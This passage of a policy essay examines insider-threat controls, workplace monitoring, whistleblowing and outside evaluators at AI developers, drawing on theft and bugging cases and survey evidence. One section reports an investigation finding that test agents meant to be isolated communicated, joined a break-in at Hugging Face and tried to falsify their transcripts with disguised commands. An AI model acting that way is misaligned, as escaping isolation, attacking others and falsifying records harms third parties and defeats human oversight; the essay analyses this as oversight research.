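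Testing the effect of follow-up is harder, because it means delaying the response to some misuse. Staff the hospital did not warn committed 326 further breaches of patients' privacy. A developer could justify a month's delay for trivial misuse, but not for anything involving weapons or cyberattacks. If the effect were as large as the hospital's, about 20 people in each group would usually be enough to detect it. If prompt contact reduced repeat misuse only from 40% to 27%, the developer would need about 200 in each group, and it may never catch that many.

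## What should be expected of insider-threat controls?

The best-documented accusations of staff taking secrets from AI developers concern three engineers, who worked at Google, xAI and OpenAI. Courts have so far confirmed only the theft at Google. Company records helped build all three cases, but nothing public suggests that they prevented any loss of secrets.

### The three cases

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its supercomputing data centres. In 2022 he began copying files to a personal account. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that Google found the copies only after he resigned in December 2023. Three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese company. It then searched the history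 of his network activity and found evidence of the uploads, some of which it had held for about a year and a half.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). On 20 August the judge upheld the theft counts but acquitted Ding of espionage (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In his view the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and the evidence did not prove that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

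In a civil complaint summarised in Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges that Xuechen Li sold about $7 million of its shares in July 2025, copied trade secrets to his own devices on the day of the second sale, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of security logs, and that Li then confessed in writing. The complaint does not name OpenAI as a defendant or allege that Li ever worked there.

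Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI from July 2025, faces one federal charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Office cameras had shown Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to use. He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026). It is still unclear whether the device recorded anyone.

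The evidence includes records of the engineer's use of an internal AI tool. According to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), about six weeks before the alleged bugging he asked an assistant built for OpenAI's staff which rooms hosted important meetings and where outside partners usually met. OpenAI had not said whether these questions raised an alert before staff found the recorder. An employee arranging a meeting might ask much the same thing, so an alert would probably have looked like a false alarm. The court papers also cite prompts about making the recorder, but a log of internal tools would not have captured these because they came from a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom prosecutors have not charged.

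The government has not charged Alfozan with spying or theft. Prosecutors say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. His lawyers reply that he had booked his family's flights to Saudi Arabia for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, and planned to come back (ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026)). On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

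The defence said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that nobody should presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They have since asked the court to return him to custody, and a hearing is set for 3 December (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

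Ding was leaving his job, and according to xAI, so was Li. The threat of dismissal does little to deter someone who has already accepted another job, which leaves only the law as a deterrent. That is a reason to check the recent file transfers of people who resign.

Three cases are too few to show how well the controls work in general. Companies may have quietly stopped other attempts, and some thefts may never have been discovered. None of the reports describes a theft of model weights, which have the strictest controls. Those controls may have prevented such thefts, or documents and conversations may have been easier to take.

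### Staff who asked for more security

Some staff at OpenAI thought its controls were too weak. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, draws on five people familiar with the matter. They said employees had raised concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

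Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's size and complexity may once have deterred some thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared code does not contain model weights. It also said it invests heavily in protection against insiders and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. That was before anyone found the recorder, so the bugging case cannot have been the reason.

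Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, the main obstacle to tighter controls is that they slow work down, and management may be less willing than some of the staff to accept the delay.

Five anonymous sources cannot show what most of OpenAI's employees think, and people who worry about security have more reason than others to talk to a reporter about it. Supporting security in general is also easier than accepting a two-day wait for access to a file. Still, the report is evidence against the assumption that researchers resist every control.

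### Limiting what one person can do

Need-to-know access lets an employee open only what her own work requires. It could stop even a spy whom no penalty would deter, because he cannot copy a file he cannot open. The same limits apply to everyone in a role, so refusing an employee access need not imply that she is under suspicion. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter limits of this kind after the OpenAI arrest.

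The US government has tried both narrow and wide access. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an official commission blamed agencies for guarding information too closely, and the agencies began to share more. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army analyst, leaked about 250,000 diplomatic cables that her job allowed her to open. The State Department then cut the military network's access to its cable database. Wide access made the leak possible, but the commission's criticism was also fair. An AI developer faces the same choice between helping teams learn from each other and making secrets harder to take.

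People work around limits that get in the way of their jobs. In a 2017 survey led by Ayal Hassidim, 73% of 299 medical staff said they had used a colleague's password to open patient records, including every doctor in specialist training. Many did so because their own accounts did not let them do their work. The survey was small and relied on self-reports. Hardware keys make passwords harder to share, but a researcher can still ask a colleague to open a file and paste the contents into a chat. The copy is then stored under weaker controls, and the access log shows the colleague's name instead of the researcher's.

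Requiring approval by two people forces a thief to recruit an accomplice or fool a colleague. Suppose that 5 of a company's 5,000 staff are malicious. If one of them requests access and the system picks an approver at random, the chance that the approver is also malicious is 4 in 4,999, or 0.08%. But if approvers grant 30% of requests without reading them, he succeeds about 30% of the time, so a careless approver is nearly 400 times as likely to let him through as a malicious one. If he can choose the approver, he will pick someone who trusts him.

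There is good evidence of such carelessness in hospitals. In a 2021 study led by Johanna Westbrook, observers at a children's hospital watched nurses give about 3,600 doses of medicine that a second nurse had to check. In more than 90% of cases the first nurse told the second what to expect, and only 1% of the checks were independent. The study found no detectable link between the mandatory checks and fewer errors. Approvers at an AI developer may take more care, because requests for model weights should be rarer and more alarming than checks that nurses do many times a day. They would probably be less careful if the company also required approval for routine files.

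Colleagues can also help each other evade a control without meaning any harm. According to the indictment of Ding, another Google employee scanned Ding's badge so that he appeared to be at the office while he was in China. The Los Angeles Times does not suggest that this person knew about the theft.

### When one alert in twelve is real

Anomaly detection software flags behaviour that is unusual for an employee or her role. Suppose again that 5 of 5,000 staff are malicious, and that over a year the software flags 90% of malicious people and 1% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 malicious people and 0.01 × 4,995 ≈ 50 innocent ones, so only about one in twelve of the people flagged is malicious.

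| Change to the example | Malicious people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Only one of the 5,000 is malicious | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| The false-alarm rate is 0.1% | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| A second check clears 80% of the innocent and 10% of the malicious | 4.1 | 10 | 29% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection. Even if the software caught every malicious employee, only 5 of its 55 alerts would be real. The assumed detection rate of 90% is also generous, given how long Google took to notice what Ding had copied.

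The false alarms add up over time. If the software checked everyone each month with the same 1% error rate, and its errors were unrelated from month to month, it would flag about 570 innocent people at least once in a year. In reality, it would tend to flag the same people repeatedly, because people with unusual jobs look unusual every month.

An alert with a one in twelve chance of being right can justify a closer look at the log, but not an accusation. An analyst could first check whether the employee's project explains what she did, which might clear most people without their knowing. Checking in secret conflicts with procedural fairness because the employee gets no chance to explain, but an employee who knows about the check could block access to evidence. xAI alleges that Li changed the password of an account holding its files on the same day the company demanded them back.

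### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms are rarely spread evenly across staff. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 staff have close family abroad, and that the software treats foreign travel and late-night logins as warning signs. If it wrongly flags 3% of the innocent people in this group and 0.5% of those outside it, that is 30 people in the group and 20 outside it. The overall error rate is still about 1%, but a fifth of the staff get three-fifths of the false alarms. People in that group may well notice, especially if security staff interview several people from the same country.

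The closest evidence on how such controls affect people comes from American universities. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics, many over undisclosed ties to China rather than spying. Several prosecutions failed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022. Around that time, a team led by the sociologist Yu Xie surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. About 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them.

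Nearly all of these scientists had done nothing wrong, and few had been investigated themselves. The survey may overstate the fear, because worried people had more reason to answer it, and hostility towards Asian Americans was high at the time for other reasons. A prosecution is far more frightening than a question from a company's security team. But AI developers rely heavily on researchers from abroad, whose visas may depend on their jobs, so even mild suspicion could seem dangerous to them.

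Official statements can spread suspicion further than the evidence supports. When the Department of Justice announced Alfozan's arrest, the director of national intelligence spoke of protecting American technology from "foreign threats", although the complaint did not allege spying. A jury convicted Ding of espionage before the judge found the evidence insufficient. Neither case proves that the suspicion was unreasonable, and the investigation of Alfozan continues. But a colleague from Saudi Arabia or China who followed the news could reasonably fear that people might suspect her because of her passport.

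A company can reduce the harm by flagging people for what they do instead of their backgrounds. Copying thousands of unrelated files is suspicious whoever does it, whereas a trip to see one's parents is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The company can also check whether the software treats one group worse than others by comparing how often it flags people from each group whom investigators later clear.

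### Why colleagues stay silent

Colleagues may notice things that software cannot, such as a grudge, sudden money or a second job. In 2004 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 23 insider attacks on banks and other financial firms. In 85% of the attacks, someone else knew at least part of what the insider was planning or doing. But most of these people were accomplices or stood to gain, and coworkers knew in only about a fifth of the cases.

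Employees who notice a colleague's worrying behaviour often don't report it. Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies studied this for the US Defense Department in 2003, through interviews and discussions with federal employees and security officials. Staff said they would report an obvious breach, such as someone taking secret papers home. They were reluctant to report drinking, debts or odd behaviour, because they did not see the connection to security and did not want to wreck a colleague's career over a private problem.

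That reluctance is partly sensible. Most people with debts never steal anything, so reports about personal troubles have the same base-rate problem as the software, and gossip and prejudice make it worse. A company would probably get more useful reports by asking staff to report a few specific acts, such as a request to borrow someone's badge, and by explaining what happens to the person reported. Friends have less reason to keep quiet if a report can lead to help as well as dismissal.

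In a 2016 report, a team led by Andrew Moore at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute also studied whether employers can reduce the number of people who want to cause harm. The team examined three insider incidents and surveyed organisations that run insider threat programmes. Organisations reported less insider misconduct where staff thought their employer valued their work, cared about them and treated them fairly. The team argued that companies should balance surveillance with this kind of support, because surveillance alone can add to the resentment behind some attacks.

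The survey was small, and cause and effect may be reversed, since a company that has just caught a thief may become harsher with everyone. The advice fits Thiel and colleagues' experiment, in which monitored people who felt fairly treated cheated less. But it is most relevant to employees who want revenge, because better treatment cannot do much about someone who has a more attractive offer. xAI says that it valued Li's work and let him cash out millions of dollars of shares, and that he still left with its secrets.

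### Searching for the source of a leak

OpenAI's security team reportedly traces leaks with a special version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. The claim comes from one anonymous source, according to *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for transparency about the tool, and legal scholars asked whether it complied with California's labour law.

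A search of this kind only identifies people who could have leaked. If 40 people opened a document and one of them passed it on, each has a 2.5% chance of being the source without further evidence. The other 39 may never learn that the security team read their messages. If they do, some will probably avoid documents they do not strictly need and stop writing down doubts about the ones they read.

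The search software also cannot distinguish an employee who sells a product plan to a competitor from one who tells a reporter about a skipped safety test, because both have opened a document and told an outsider about it. The law may protect the second employee, depending on what she reported and to whom. A company that promises not to punish whistleblowers can still frighten them by searching for leakers, because they have to trust it to stop pursuing them once it learns who they are.

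It is hard to tell how many people such searches deter. AIWI selected 30 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety, and says these outnumber the named cases it found over almost a decade. It attributes the preference for anonymity to fear of retaliation. That is plausible, but an organisation that helps whistleblowers has reason to emphasise the danger, and press interest in AI also grew over those years.

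The searches have not stopped everyone from leaking. Someone told reporters about the search tool itself, and months later five people described OpenAI's security problems to Reuters. There is no record of those who decided to say nothing, so many people may have stayed silent even if leaks continued at a steady rate.

### What staff will tolerate, avoid and resent

The percentages in the table are again judgements, since no study has tested any of these predictions on the staff of a frontier developer.

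| Prediction | Confidence | Evidence, and how well it carries over | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff tolerate strict access limits, logging and two-person approval for model weights | 85% | Anthropic's existing controls, without reported protest, and OpenAI staff who wanted more security; direct but thin | Controls on weights rank among the main complaints in anonymous surveys or exit interviews |
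| Staff work around need-to-know limits on code and research documents they use every day | 80% | Shared passwords in hospitals and bankers' private phones; carries over fairly well | Forwarding and pasting of restricted material is no more common in newly restricted teams than in teams still waiting for the limits |
| Where requests are frequent, approvers stop reading most of them within a year | 75% | Nurses' double-checks; fair, though approvers of access requests may fear theft more | Approvers refuse at least nine in ten of the improper test requests that the security team plants |
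| Colleagues report few personal warning signs, even after training | 70% | Interviews with US federal staff; weaker, because government secrecy rules are stricter | Most staff who say in an anonymous survey that they noticed such signs also say they reported them |
| A publicised search of staff messages for leakers reduces trust and candid written criticism | 80% | Studies of chilling effects and the dispute at Meta; moderate, with no direct measurement | Trust and the amount of written criticism do not fall compared with a similar company that made no such search |
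| Alerts based on travel or foreign contacts reduce trust most among foreign nationals | 80% | Xie's survey of scientists; moderate, because it concerned government prosecutions | Trust falls equally, or not at all, across nationalities after the alerts begin |

Controls on weights are the easiest to accept because few people need to handle weights, the danger of theft is obvious, and the same rules apply to everyone who handles them. Limits on everyday documents interrupt far more people for a benefit they rarely see. A developer can make workarounds less tempting by answering reasonable access requests within minutes, and can treat frequent requests for the same file as a sign that the limit on it is misplaced.

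The prediction about leak searches depends on how a company conducts them. A search limited to one stolen file and approved by someone outside the security team would probably reduce trust less than an open-ended reading of everyone's messages. Its effect on trust may also be temporary if the company clears innocent people quickly and tells them so.

Need-to-know limits and two-person approval would probably prevent more theft than alerts, because they can stop an act before it happens and do not require the company to guess who is malicious. Alerts are still useful for finding thefts that were not prevented, as xAI reportedly did within weeks by reviewing its logs. In the example above, a company that relied mainly on alerts would investigate about eleven innocent people for every guilty one, and would need those eleven to keep trusting it.

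## Will staff and executives accept oversight that covers them too?

The people who commission a record of company decisions are also its subjects, and they can limit what it covers, who reads it and how much of it the public sees. An executive who approves a release without the promised safety tests may therefore be able to choose whether that decision is recorded, a choice that an engineer who copies files does not have.

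OpenAI commissioned a review of its chief executive, Sam Altman, but kept the full report private. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days. The law firm WilmerHale then interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of new directors. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found nothing that required his removal. It published only a short summary, so outsiders cannot judge whether the documents support that conclusion.

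### Auditors under pressure

Internal auditors check their own employer's work, and executives often pressure them. In a 2015 study for the Institute of Internal Auditors' research foundation, Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America. Some 55% said they had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% said they had been told to stay away from a high-risk area. Almost a third said they had been made to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

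A larger worldwide survey by the same institute found a lower rate, with about one in four heads of audit reporting pressure to change a finding. The first survey's rate may have been higher because auditors with a grievance were keener to answer it. Neither survey shows how often the auditors gave in.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors are more honest when the company they audit does not choose or pay them. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 of these factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and a second team repeated some of their measurements.

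Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody knows which mattered most. A pollution reading is also far easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI developer assessed its risks honestly. Still, the old system closely resembles one in which an AI company picks its own evaluators.

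### Programmes that protect the people at the top

Many large companies have a compliance programme that includes a code of conduct, training and a hotline. Since 1991, US sentencing guidelines have let courts reduce a company's fine if its programme is effective, so a company can benefit from displaying a programme even if nobody behaves differently. Marie McKendall and colleagues (2002) compared large American companies' ethics programmes with their workplace safety violations, and found no fewer violations where the programmes were more extensive. However, companies may adopt a programme because they have a poor record, which could hide a real benefit in this comparison.

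Linda Treviño, Gary Weaver and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 employees of six large American companies in the 1990s. Employees who believed their company's ethics programme existed mainly to protect top management from blame saw more misconduct and were less willing to report it. Results were better where employees thought leaders cared about ethics and the company followed up on reports. Seeing a lot of misconduct may instead have made employees cynical about the programme. The finding still gives AI developers a reason to include executives in any record they keep, because staff who see executives exempted may conclude that the record exists to protect top management.

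Frequent use of an internal reporting hotline can be a good sign. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines, perhaps because their staff trusted the hotline and managers heard about problems early. A developer that rewarded executives for having few reports would give them a reason to discourage reporting.

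### What happens to people who speak up

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. These were famous cases involving a lot of money. In a 2021 report on ordinary workplaces, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Retaliation in such surveys can mean anything from being fired to being snubbed, and the employees judged for themselves why they had been treated that way.

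Staff at AI developers have had particular reasons to worry. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after the press reported it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 partly because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, most of them from OpenAI, called on AI companies to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body.

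An employee can criticise an AI developer in public and keep working there. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly objected to the company's subpoenas to non-profit groups that had criticised it, and wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career. OpenAI later disbanded the team he led but kept him on as its "chief futurist".

Other insiders have gone to journalists anonymously. AIWI found that the press was the main route in most of the anonymous cases it collected. The number of people behind each story ranged from one to more than 30. Eight people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to former employees of X and xAI, safety teams repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could produce sexual images of children, but the warnings did not settle the matter, and the story later reached *The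 Washington Post*.

Some of the sources in AIWI's cases were Pentagon officials, so the cases are weaker evidence about AI companies' own staff than the total suggests. AIWI also lists what happened after each story, such as Meta revising its rules on chatbots' conversations with children, but the list does not always establish that the story was the cause. There seems to be no large public survey of whether staff across several frontier developers trust their internal reporting channels.

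### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. Largely with AI help, they worked through more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

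They established from these records that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as different ones, though all the examples METR found were small tests.

OpenAI chose the dates METR could cover. The two sides agreed on seven questions and left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it investigated the incident and what it planned to fix. A later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope. Within that scope, METR could reconstruct in detail what the agents did, but it did not judge the decisions of the people who ran them.

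The first records OpenAI supplied were also incomplete. OpenAI gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited it back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. METR says the extra data led it to expand and revise its findings significantly.

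METR then checked the larger set itself by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Random checks like this make gaps hard to hide. If missing agents had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have only a 0.6% chance of containing none of theirs (0.95¹⁰⁰). The method cannot detect messages sent outside the board, and METR found that the agents had sometimes sent such messages.

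METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected its judgement in drafting the report and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an auditor who needs the company's permission to come back is in much the same position as the auditors in Gujarat under the old system.

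METR said the OpenAI researchers were open and helpful. That is weak evidence that staff accept scrutiny of themselves, because the investigation was about the agents and OpenAI had invited it.

### Who sets the evaluators' terms?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in September to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He wants these "embedded evaluators" to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that the evaluators can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, and can speak directly to employees. The evaluators' work would therefore cover executives too.

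Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports such broad access by arguing that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo stands to benefit from the idea because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound, since nobody can check those controls by testing a finished model from outside.

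Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators changed during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review for METR, but did neither. They took on the review before Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and they did not have that access themselves. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the new access covered six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto their findings.

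In November, METR published its first results from deeper access. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and interviewed about 15 employees. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

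| Review | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents (METR, August) | Set the dates, agree the questions and redact non-public information | Redacted some details, which METR could say |
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic (Jurkovic and colleagues, October) | Veto publication or redact anything | Neither |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic (METR, November) | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence, which METR could say |

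Anthropic had the most power over the October review but didn't use it. That review relied only on Anthropic's own risk report, so it probably contained little that the company minded people reading. The November team saw much more, so Anthropic had far more to hide from competitors. Redactions are likely to increase as evaluators get deeper access, even from a company acting in good faith.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR can publish an unwelcome conclusion, but weaker evidence that outsiders can check one, because they cannot see most of the evidence behind it.

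*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September, before METR got its new terms, that it was not. METR had too few staff and was socially close to the people it evaluated, the paper said, and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Losing the veto weakened Anthropic's control over publication, but the access arrangement is still voluntary. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up this kind of evaluation.

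Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers but can still come under pressure. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said her superiors fired her in 2012 because she would not soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

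In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that Congress require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI development. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while start-ups and makers of small custom models cannot. Congress could exempt small companies, as California's SB 53 mostly does, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter.

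If Sacks is right about the costs, Amodei's support for the law is weak evidence that executives will accept oversight when it hurts them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts for similar reasons that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A better test will be whether executives agree to terms that can embarrass them personally.

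### What staff have signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the number had passed 1,200 a day later.

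Signing the letter took little courage at some of these companies, because Amodei signed too and OpenAI endorsed the idea in a company statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Signing also didn't commit anyone to letting an evaluator read their messages. A researcher can want the government to be able to slow her industry and still object to having her prompts logged. At Meta, more than 1,800 people signed the petition against recording staff computers, and some of them may well support outside oversight of the company.

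VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees with these fears have a reason to want someone outside the company to check its leaders' decisions.

When OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive in 2023, however, the staff took his side. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The board had given them very little explanation, so many probably saw a badly handled dismissal rather than legitimate oversight. The crisis also put at risk their upcoming chance to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Whatever their motives, this is the clearest case of staff at an AI developer having to choose between a chief executive and the body meant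 to oversee him.

### Reasons to welcome scrutiny, and to fear it

Many people joined these companies because they worried about AI. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He believes this pushes competitors to adopt the same practices. He offers no figures, but if he is right, a company may gain recruits by accepting evaluators and lose some by throwing them out.

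Oversight can also protect careful staff. Suppose an engineer asks for two more weeks of testing, her manager refuses, and the model then causes harm. A complete record would show that she had asked. Without one, she has to rely on her manager's memory or on copies she may have had no right to keep. Police officers came to value body cameras for much the same reason.

The same record could ruin the manager, and the company may have to hand it over in a lawsuit. Antitrust litigation against Google gives some idea of how people respond to that risk. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats as evidence, because it had let each employee decide whether to keep messages that otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. Evidence at a later trial showed that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had asked in 2021 to switch off the history of a group chat and had then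 tried to delete the request. Google said it took its duty to preserve documents seriously. The litigation concerned competition law, but it involved senior people at a company that builds frontier AI, so it is a closer match to AI developers than the example of the bankers.

Competition gives companies another reason to stay closed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to slowing down, and the same reasoning fits openness. Suppose two developers each score 3 if both open their decision records to outsiders, and 1 if neither does. If only one opens its records, it scores 0 and its rival, which learns from whatever leaks, scores 4. Each does better by staying closed whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were open than if both were closed. A law that binds both would solve this problem.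 Anthropic acted before any such law existed, so its leaders presumably expected a benefit that these invented scores don't include, such as trust or recruits.

Owning shares can affect how staff, as well as executives, respond to oversight. An employee whose savings are mostly in her employer's stock loses money if an evaluator publishes something alarming about the company. She might still want evaluators to prevent a disaster, which would hurt her more, but the loss from an alarming report is immediate and the disaster may never happen.

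### Who will resist what

These percentages are judgements too. The evidence about executives comes mainly from other industries and from a few public cases.

| Prediction | Confidence | Main evidence, and how well it carries over | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most research staff favour outside evaluators who can read records of company decisions | 75% | The July letter and reported unease; fair, though signatories chose themselves | Fewer than half agree in an anonymous survey |
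| Support falls when the records include their own prompts and messages | 85% | The dispute at Meta and studies of chilling effects; good | Support is equal when half the staff answer about company decisions and half about their own messages |
| Executives accept evaluators but keep the right to limit scope or redact evidence | 85% | METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic; direct, but only a few reviews | By the end of 2027, most new reviews by embedded evaluators have neither limit |
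| No frontier developer voluntarily gives an outside body a complete copy of its executives' safety decisions by the end of 2027 | 85% | Pressure on internal auditors, and fear of lawsuits; moderate | A developer does so and the outside body confirms it |
| Executives put fewer doubts in writing once outsiders can read the record | 75% | Bankers' phones and Google's chats; fairly good | Written objections stay as common as before in decisions that evaluators can read |
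| Most staff with a serious concern about an executive avoid a reporting channel that executives control | 70% | Surveys on retaliation and AIWI's cases; moderate | Most people who say in an anonymous survey that they had such a concern also say they used the channel |

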